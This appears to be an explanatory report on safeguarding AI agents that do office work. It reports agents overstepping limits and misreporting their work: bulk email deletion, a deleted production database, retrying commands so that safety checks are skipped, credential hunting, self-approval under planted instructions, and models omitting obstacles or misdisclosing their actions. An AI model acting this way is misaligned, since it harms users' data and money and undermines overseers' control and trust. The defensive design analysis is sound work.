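Watching is useful when the harness can't tell what a click will do, because the person can see the page. But ten minutes of watching costs $5 at $30 an hour, as much as ten prompts in the earlier example, and it removes most of the reason for having an agent. One of Magentic-UI's participants said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". The mode can detect whether someone is at the computer but not whether they are paying attention. The bookkeeper could reasonably watch the agent's first session on a new supplier portal,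 then stop.

OpenAI has replaced much of this product line and now marks its 2025 launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, as outdated. But its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, still lists confirmations for high-impact actions, refusals of forbidden tasks and watch mode on certain sites. A product needs to ask people good questions whether it keeps these prompts or hands most of them to an automated reviewer.

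### What a sound request contains

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms have converged on the same basic sequence. The agent pauses before a consequential action, a person receives structured information, and the agent resumes only after the person makes an explicit decision, which the system records. Whether that decision is meaningful depends on the details of these steps. Here is an invented request for the £1,450 payment.

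| Part | What the bookkeeper sees |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | Pay £1,450.00 to Harlow Paper, account ending 4471, today. The bank can't recall the payment. |
| Reason for asking | The payment is over £500. |
| Her instruction | "File this month's supplier invoices and pay the ones that are due." |
| Evidence | Invoice 2093 is due today and unpaid. The account matches the ledger. The company paid Harlow Paper the same amount nine days ago, for invoice 2071. |
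| Who may answer | The bookkeeper, or the finance manager if she is away |
| How to answer | Approve, refuse or change, with a passkey on her phone |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today. Without an answer, the harness won't pay. |

Showing the exact effect and the evidence raises the catch rate. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people increasingly complete prompts. Adding the exact values to a short description of the action raised the catch rate from 45.0% to 56.7%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps raised it to 67.5%. The best version, at 75.8%, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence.

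The last improvement is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from nearly 20 points better to about 4 points worse. People decided faster with the linked version, taking a median of 33.2 seconds versus 38.6. When the danger lay in a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version. A company with limited time should start with the exact values and the user's own words.

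The harness should take these facts from its own records and from the ledger, because the agent may have read a planted instruction and its summary could make a bad payment sound routine. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. If the harness can't establish a fact, it should write that in the request, for example "No delivery record found", rather than leave the bookkeeper a blank space.

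If the harness has enough evidence to establish a violation, it should block the action without asking. Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks where data came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions instead of informing a person, it cut the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The harness should ask a person about matters that the records can't settle, such as whether Harlow Paper's last delivery arrived damaged.

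The person who answers an agent's request must have the authority to decide. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes a test in which an agent could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the agent tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala proposes that the application refuse such attempts and offer a backup approver if company policy names one. He also proposes that the system check that the approver still has authority at the moment the change is made. For example, a trainee in the accounts department should not be able to approve a payment that she couldn't make herself.

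The agent must not be able to approve its own requests. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in 24 attack scenarios, and no attack succeeded with its protections on. With the protections off, planted instructions led the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. An agent that controls the bookkeeper's desktop can click any button on it, including "Approve". Vuppala recommends that riskier requests require something an agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a tap on a passkey (a sign-in key stored on a person's device). He considers a signed-in session enough for smaller decisions.

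Each approval should cover a single action, carried out once. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the action a system carries out can differ from the one its user approved, so the harness has to compare the pending payment with the approved one just before it pays. If the amount or the account has changed, it requests approval again. The harness also has to handle lost confirmations. If the bank receives a payment but the agent never gets the confirmation, the agent may retry, and the service should return the original result instead of paying twice.

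The bookkeeper may also want to give an answer other than yes or no. Four of the 12 participants in Magentic-UI's study asked for a third option. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can ask for simple confirmation or return control to a person, who changes the details or adds information before the action runs. With that option, the bookkeeper could correct the amount to £1,305 because part of the order never came, and the harness would check the new payment against the rules before making it.

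An approval needs to expire because the facts behind it can change. By Monday, a colleague may have paid the invoice or Harlow Paper may have withdrawn it. If nobody answers a request in time, the harness should treat the silence as a refusal, continue with the work that doesn't depend on the answer, and list the unpaid invoice for someone to review in the morning. This will sometimes make a payment late, so where a late fee would be serious, as with taxes, the company should name a second approver and send the request well before the deadline.

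## Stopping, undoing and recording what the agent does

Some wrong actions will get past the rules, the reviewer and the bookkeeper. The damage they do depends on how quickly someone can stop the agent and how much of its work the company can reverse.

### An agent that deleted its user's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, let the open-source agent OpenClaw manage her email. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). She had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

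According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had earned Yue's trust by working well on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and the harness probably dropped her instruction to confirm when it shortened the long conversation, a process called compaction. An ask rule in the harness would have survived compaction. The small test couldn't reveal the problem, but a trial on a full copy of the inbox might have.

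The agent also had permission to delete mail, with no limit on how many messages it could delete. In *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data*, Feig, whose company sells software for connecting agents to other services, recommends removing delete permission at the account level. Feig also considers "confirm before acting" too vague and suggests telling the agent to list its planned changes and wait for explicit approval. The clearer instruction is worth having, but compaction can remove it just as easily.

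Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue's screenshots show her using instant messaging to order the agent to stop. Her message went to the agent, so it could work only if the model read it and obeyed. She needed a control on her phone that acted on the harness or on her email account. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise protects her no more than her original instruction did, because both are only text in a conversation.

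### A stop control outside the agent

A dependable stop control runs separately from the agent and works whatever the model does. When the bookkeeper presses "Stop" on her phone, this should happen:

1. The harness refuses all further requests from the agent and from any second agent it has started.
2. The operating system ends the programs that the agent has running.
3. The identity service cancels the agent's tokens.
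4. The payment system freezes any payments that have not gone out.

Cancelling the tokens matters because the agent may have started work on another machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop discussed this problem. An agent can use many connected services, so isolating one computer may not contain it. Some services check only a token's expiry date, so a cancelled token keeps working there until it expires. This is another reason to give tokens short lifetimes. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's own login, the company has to lock her out too.

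The company should test the stop control before relying on it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that a stopped agent has ceased all activity and lost its access. The company needs to test agents that work together in the same drill. For the invoice agent, an administrator could press "Stop" halfway through a batch of test payments and then try the agent's tokens from another machine.

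A person may be too slow to press the stop button. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that many organisations that wrote to NIST about agent security wanted a way to revoke access at machine speed. The harness should therefore stop the agent automatically in some cases, such as when the agent reaches a spending limit or the log stops recording.

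Stopping an agent can itself cause problems. If the invoice agent stops after making a payment but before marking the invoice as paid, the next session may pay it again. The harness should mark each payment as pending before sending it, and compare pending payments with the bank's records before the agent restarts. A stop can also be too broad. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises listing an agent's accounts, keys and tokens in advance and deciding what the team can isolate without breaking other work.

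It is also unclear who should control the stop button when a vendor's agent runs inside a company's software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this question in connection with a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to halt them. A button controlled by the developer might stop the agents of thousands of customers at once, but a company's accounts department, for example, needs one that stops only its own agent.

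### Undoing changes to files

A snapshot is a copy of a folder or disk at one moment. If the harness takes one before each task, the company can restore any invoice that the agent deletes or overwrites. Restoring the whole folder also discards whatever colleagues have saved since, so it is better to restore only the files that the agent changed. Version control makes this easier because it records each change separately, with its author.

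Saved copies don't help if the agent can delete them, so snapshots should belong to an account that the agent can't use. Similarly, a mail system can move deleted messages to a bin for 30 days, but this protects them only if the agent has no permission to empty the bin.

For larger changes, such as correcting the addresses of 200 suppliers, the agent can edit a copy of the supplier list. Ordinary software then compares the copy with the original, and the bookkeeper sees the differences before the harness applies them. If 3 account numbers have also changed, the harness can reject the whole batch, since nobody asked for those changes.

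### A one-day hold on payments

Restoring a snapshot can't reverse a payment, but the company can delay payments. Under a one-day hold, the harness puts each payment the agent makes into a queue. The bookkeeper gets a list of them each afternoon and can cancel any of them. The rest go out the next day, and the agent can't release them early. Rule 8 of the agent's policy currently allows a payment only when the invoice is due, so the company would have to let the agent queue it a day earlier.

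The hold reduces the value of asking about each payment. In the earlier calculation, the smallest loss worth a prompt was *c* / (*p* × *d*), where *c* is the cost of asking, *p* the chance that the payment is bad and *d* the chance that the bookkeeper catches a bad one when asked. If checking the list catches a share *h* of bad payments, this becomes

*c* / (*p* × *d* × (1 − *h*)).

Suppose a prompt costs 50p, 1 payment in 1,000 is bad and the bookkeeper catches half the bad ones she is asked about. Without a hold, a prompt is worth its cost for payments above £1,000. If the list also catches half the bad payments, that threshold rises to £2,000, which is the most the agent may pay. The company could then drop rule 5, which requires approval for payments over £500.

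| Requested payment | Without a hold | With a one-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| £340 to a known supplier | The harness pays | The harness queues it |
| £1,450 to a known supplier | The harness asks | The harness queues it |
| £340 for a possible duplicate invoice | The harness asks | The harness still asks, because silence would release the payment |
| £340 for an overdue invoice, to go out at once | The harness pays | The harness asks, because the payment would skip the hold |
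| £340 to an account number that isn't in the ledger | The harness refuses | The harness refuses |

The hold doesn't make the last payment safe, because a false account number is likely to look just as plausible the next day. It also achieves nothing if the bookkeeper stops reading the list. The company could check whether she reads it by occasionally adding fake payments that never reach the bank and counting how many she cancels. If she catches far fewer than half, rule 5 should stay in place.

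### Limits on amount and rate

A hold gives people time to notice a mistake, and a limit caps the loss if they don't. The invoice agent might have a limit of £5,000 a day, which leaves some room above the £3,870 total of its nine planned payments this month. If it makes bad payments, the company can lose at most £5,000 a day, whatever their number or size. The bank should enforce this limit so that it covers every session.

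Rate limits restrict how many actions the agent can take in a given time. If Yue's agent had needed permission after every 10 deletions, she would have lost 10 emails before it first asked her. A gateway between the agent and its tools can also check for unusual behaviour. IT Brew cites an executive at the security company ProCircular who suggests checking for sudden spikes in calls or unusually large requests for data. Month-end work also causes spikes, so a company using the agent should base these limits on its busiest ordinary day.

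### What nobody can undo

Limiting the number of actions an agent can take does little to prevent disclosure, because a single email can contain the whole payroll. Once a stranger has the file, the company can't make them forget it or delete every copy. Replacing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but the company has no such remedy for leaked salaries or dates of birth. It can take down a public upload, but someone may already have downloaded it.

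A sent message is also permanent, and others may act on it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by an executive at the security company Mitiga, cites Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026. The tip went undetected for 72 days.

Other actions are irreversible only in some circumstances. A bank may be able to recall a transfer if the money is still in the receiving account. A deletion is final only if no other copy exists. The company should find out which of these circumstances apply to its systems before the agent starts, and use deny rules or drafts for any action it can't reverse.

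### What a useful log contains

After a bad payment, the company needs to know how it happened, and a chat transcript may not show which rule allowed the payment or whether the bank received it. Here is an invented log entry for a payment to Harlow Paper, made under the original policy without a hold.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| User and instruction | The bookkeeper: "File this month's supplier invoices and pay the ones that are due." |
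| Agent | Invoice agent, with its own login, and the version of the model |
| Exact request | Pay Harlow Paper £1,450.00 for invoice 2093 |
| Material read beforehand | The ledger, 14 emails and their attachments |
| Permission rule | Rule 5, in version 12 of the policy |
| Approval | The bookkeeper, at 10:42, with a passkey |
| Result | The bank's payment reference; invoice 2093 changed from "unpaid" to "paid" |

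The log needs the policy's version number because rule 5 may have changed by the time anyone investigates. It also needs the material the agent read. Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators can't count on reproducing an incident by running the task again.

Refused requests belong in the log too. If the agent tried three times to change Harlow Paper's bank details before it made a strange payment, the refusals may show which email misled it. The company should keep passwords and tokens out of the log and limit who can read it, since it will contain a lot of private information. It also has to keep entries long enough to investigate problems found late, since a log deleted after 30 days would not have helped anyone investigate a message that went unnoticed for 72 days.

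### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of a mistake while following a planted instruction or tidying up files. The Mitiga executive writes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and advises treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and not as evidence. The harness should write the log and send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions.

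The log can also make tampering visible. Each entry gets a fingerprint, a short string that software computes from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

*F*ₙ = *H*(*E*ₙ, *F*ₙ₋₁).

Here, *E*ₙ is the text of entry *n*, *F*ₙ is its fingerprint, and *H* is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to another system.

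Fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, but the company can check this by comparing the log with other organisations' records, such as the bank's list of payments. This works best if the agent has its own login.

### Halting and restarting after an incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the most detailed official advice on halting agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An unauthorised financial transaction can qualify. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

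NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to decide in advance how to respond to incidents, automate the enforcement of those responses, and build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent. They also recommend drills. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies' shutdown policies cover unintended activity by the agent, failed controls, and monitors that break or are tampered with. An agent should therefore stop when nobody can see what it is doing, even if it seems to be working normally.

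National Law Review explains that, after an incident, the practices call for automatically shutting down the affected run, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the agent accessed. Investigators should preserve the evidence and have people verify the main facts. Any models they use for cross-checking should come from a different model family. Before the agent restarts, the organisation rebuilds its software from versions known to be sound, tests the shutdown mechanism and the other controls, and checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Senior leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want executives more personally involved in such decisions.

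The agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, which leaves a gap that matters for offices: the planted invoice would not be a control incident, even if the agent paid a criminal. The Mitiga executive criticises this definition, and also objects that the layers the agencies say to monitor leave out the logins and access tokens that deployed agents act through. A company should follow the same steps whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker misled it.

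Suppose the invoice agent pays a £340 invoice twice because a supplier sent it under two numbers. The company stops the agent, asks the supplier for a refund and adds a rule that requires approval for a second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within 30 days. It then tests the new rules on the logged requests, without contacting the bank. One run is enough to show whether the rules would have stopped the second payment. If the company had changed an automated reviewer's instructions instead, it would have to repeat the test many times, because the reviewer's answers can vary.

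## What the model itself contributes, and where it falls short

Suppose Harlow Paper has sent an invoice for £340, due today, and the ledger shows it as unpaid. Rule 8 allows the invoice agent to pay it. But the accounts mailbox also has a message from a warehouse colleague saying that the paper arrived soaked and is going back. Nobody thought to write a permission rule for this. An agent that has read the message and understands what the bookkeeper wants will leave the invoice unpaid and tell her why. The message could be a forgery, but acting on it only delays a payment.

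### What training adds to rules

Rules can test only the conditions that someone wrote down beforehand, but training can cover some of what they leave out. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model it released in September, describes training on many examples of how the company's principles apply in practice, including what common sense means for an agent. OpenAI also trains the model to take care before consequential actions.

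A well-trained model can often work out what a vague instruction means, and can ask the user when it can't. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For long tasks, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive. The invoice agent could guess how the company names its files and tell the user afterwards, but it should ask what "due" means before it pays anyone.

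Training also affects what an agent does after the harness refuses a request. The agent may try another route to the same end. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent got a login error and searched the computer for other credentials. A better response is to report the obstacle or look for a way forward that respects the reason for the refusal.

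OpenAI measured this by starting some tests just after an agent had encountered a refusal or a warning. In another test, it gave agents extremely hard security exercises and planted nearby a vulnerable system that was not their target. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at their highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
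|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that Auto-review had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an access error or policy warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted system | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have trained on them. The improvement is large, though Astra still tried to get around nearly one warning in five, mostly in low-stakes situations. It is also uncertain how well such tests predict behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

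### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's programming agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. On July 18, he wrote on X that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze and shutdown and deletes our entire database". This was the production database, which was in live use. SFist (2025) reports from Lemkin's screenshots that the agent had also disregarded a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

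The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, according to Fortune (2025). LatestLY reproduces his later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent why this had happened, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. These replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked for an explanation produces a plausible one whether or not it matches what went on inside the model.

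Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on July 20, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible". He promised a refund and an investigation. Over the weekend, Replit had begun rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Masad also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

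All of these fixes change the software around the model. The agent could write to the production database throughout the freeze, so the freeze held only as long as the model complied. Instructing a model not to take an action makes the action less likely, but permissions determine whether the system will carry it out. If the development and production databases are separate, an agent working on the development copy has no route to the live one. According to The Stack, Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production that "ignores all orders and deletes your database". A company can use such a tool if the harness or the database also enforces the most important orders.

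### How much a written instruction helps

Instructions are still worth writing. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The added restriction removed nearly all of this behaviour, but 2 runs in 500 would still be too many if each could empty a bank account.

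Training a model to ask for permission doesn't ensure that it will wait for the user's answer. In a set of runs chosen because they were likely to produce such behaviour, Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81%, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

OpenAI's tests of office work had similar results. OpenAI put agents into realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items. Every task could be completed safely. The tests were run with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the model must get the user's approval. The table gives the share of tests with each outcome.

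| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The rates for single outcomes presumably cover only the tasks in which that outcome could occur, since some are higher than the overall rate. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths and Astra's by about a third, but made no clear difference to Astra's data leaks. Even with the policy, the better model made an unauthorised transaction in about 1 test in 23. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so the models should do better on an ordinary month of invoices.

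An earlier benchmark, *OS-Harm* (2025), tested agents on 150 tasks in desktop applications. It found that leading models of the time complied with many harmful requests, were fairly vulnerable to planted instructions and occasionally took unsafe actions unprompted. Its tasks differ from OpenAI's, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much agents have improved since.

### Overeager actions in ordinary work

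Tests designed to provoke mistakes don't show how often mistakes happen in normal use. To estimate this, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had each model redo the last part of each task, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitoring model flagged 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI defines as an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

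Most of the misbehaviour in this kind of work comes from eagerness to finish the task and from treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, while posing as the service that held the token. In another, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour to repair failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission on three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions.

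These are failures of least privilege, and a company can prevent both outside the model, the first by using a token that the agent can't read and the second by enforcing a rule that an agent can't grant permissions. They matter more because Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, even though most other kinds of flags became less common.

The estimate is limited because the tasks come from one company's programmers and the grading depends on a model that reads the agent's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so the grading model may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. The tool responses were realistic enough that a judging model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time.

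### Separating the model from the harness

The tests that Trajectory Labs ran in July 2026 come closest to measuring the two contributions separately. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which planted text was meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak sensitive data, commit financial fraud or help steal a login. It ran each scenario 10 times, for 720 attempts, first with permission checks off and then with the product's automated reviewer on. Anthropic commissioned the tests and reports how often the attacks succeeded.

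| Model and product | Without added safeguards | With the automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks without Auto-review and 42 with it, so the reviewer cut successes by about 69%. The choice of model gave much more protection in this test than the reviewer did. The Claude models without a reviewer resisted attacks better than Sol with one.

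The table shows little about how much auto mode adds for Claude. Anthropic tested Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Attacks could also still succeed against a model that scored zero. With no successes in 720 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%, and repeated runs of the same 72 scenarios are less informative than independent attempts.

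Other features of the tests complicate the comparison between companies. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the results. None of the attacks were therefore tuned to the models being compared, though a real attacker could do that tuning. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand. The agents used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their browser extensions. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks than on text, so the missing safeguards may have mattered. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

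Benchmarks that count repeated attempts give more cause for concern. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) reports a benchmark of planted instructions on which attackers beat Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Sol's different results suggest that the tests differed, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. For an accounts mailbox, the 15-attempt figure is more useful because an attacker can send 15 emails as easily as one.

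A determined researcher can find attacks that a fixed set misses. The attack on auto mode that Johann Rehberger reported in August was against Opus 5, one of the combinations that scored zero. Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few cases the agent tried to stop the harmful code after it had started, but auto mode blocked the attempt, which shows that a harness can also interfere with a model's good judgement.

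### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A newer model isn't always better at staying within its limits. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

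The model had also become more capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles. If the supplier portal is down, for example, a persistent invoice agent will keep looking for a way to get the invoices. That persistence is useful, but it could also lead the agent to exceed its scope by trying a colleague's login.

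The decision was separate from an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the incident involved a different model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI kept the underlying base model for later versions and planned to look for the cause of the problem and do further training that rewards the right behaviour.

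The next version came out on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Zvi, a blogger who reviews such reports closely, expects these tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder, so he considers similar scores a loss of ground. An invoice agent that omits obstacles might report that the month's filing was complete without mentioning two attachments that wouldn't open. The bookkeeper could find the gap in a log that the harness writes, but probably not in the agent's summary.

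### Whether better models make outer limits unnecessary

OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the main way to avoid harm from misaligned behaviour in a large deployment, and adds, "There is no substitute for this." It doesn't propose dropping other protections, and it extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. But its results could support the argument that strict limits were a temporary measure for weaker models. The reasoning would be that if a model resists nearly every planted instruction and doesn't retry refused actions, most of what a strict harness blocks will be legitimate work, such as replacing a damaged invoice file.

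The argument is reasonable for actions that are easy to undo. For other actions, it accounts only for how often the model errs, but the expected loss also depends on how much work the agent does and how much harm each error causes.

The rate of serious flags fell by 53% between Sol and Astra. A company that then gives the agent a little more than twice as many tasks will have as many serious errors as before. Each error may also do more damage, because people give capable agents larger jobs and broader access than they would give weaker ones. In a long session at Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to end processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

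A more skilled model can also complete harmful actions that a weaker one would attempt but fail to complete. UK AISI counted how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. The 29.2% is higher than the 60 in 499 (12%) that OpenAI quotes, perhaps because it covers a different set of runs. Some of the gap between the models may reflect ability rather than how often they tried. The tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so the rates don't predict what it would do in real work.

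The reply seems stronger than the claim, especially since GPT-6.1 Astra got worse on the behaviour that would have to replace the limits. OpenAI noticed the regression before release, but a company that relies on the model's restraint has to trust its vendor to catch every such regression before release.

A better model justifies fewer questions. In the earlier calculation, halving the chance that a payment is bad doubles the smallest payment worth asking about. If £500 was the right threshold in rule 5 for the old model, the company could therefore raise it to £1,000. Removing the bank's £5,000 daily limit, however, would save the bookkeeper no work in an ordinary month, because the agent's payments stay below it.

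## How the burden is divided between model developer, harness builder, deploying organisation and user

Any of four parties could stop a bad payment by the invoice agent. The model developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions, the harness builder can write software that blocks the payment, the company can give the agent a bank account with a low limit, and the bookkeeper can reject the payment. But if each party assumes that another will act, perhaps nobody will, so they need to agree beforehand who does what.

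A sensible principle is to assign each duty to the party best able to carry it out. Similarly, economists who study accident law argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For a computer-use system, the best-placed party is usually the one that both knows what a safeguard should do and controls the part of the system that implements it. The model developer, for example, controls training but does not know which of the deploying organisation's folders holds the payroll.

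When one party knows what a safeguard requires and another controls the code, they have to share the duty. For example, the deploying company knows which payments need approval, but the harness builder writes the code that checks them. The builder supplies a working rule that makes the system ask for approval, and the company sets the payment threshold, such as £500.

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an early attempt to set out good practice for agents, distinguished three parties: the model developer, the system deployer and the user. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists six, adding companies that provide agent platforms, those that build finished systems on them, and those that supply tools and connections to other services. Having more parties makes it easier for a duty to be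 overlooked.

### Eight duties

The table applies the principle to eight duties. The party that checks should not be the party that acts, for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a lock to require two keys.

| Duty | Who acts | Why that party | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting planted instructions | Model developer | Only it can retrain the model | Outside testers, using attacks the developer hasn't seen |
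| Enforcing permission rules | Harness builder | Its code sits between every request and the action | The deploying organisation, by attempting forbidden actions before launch |
| Shipping safe defaults | Harness builder | One change reaches every customer | Outside reviewers, and the customer's administrator at installation |
| Scoping accounts | Deploying organisation | Only it can set up restricted logins to its own mailbox and bank | An administrator who didn't set them up |
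| Naming approvers | Deploying organisation | It knows who has the authority and the expertise | A manager who isn't one of the approvers |
| Testing | Each party for its own part, the deploying organisation for the whole | Only the organisation has its own data, suppliers and accounts | Someone who didn't build or configure the system |
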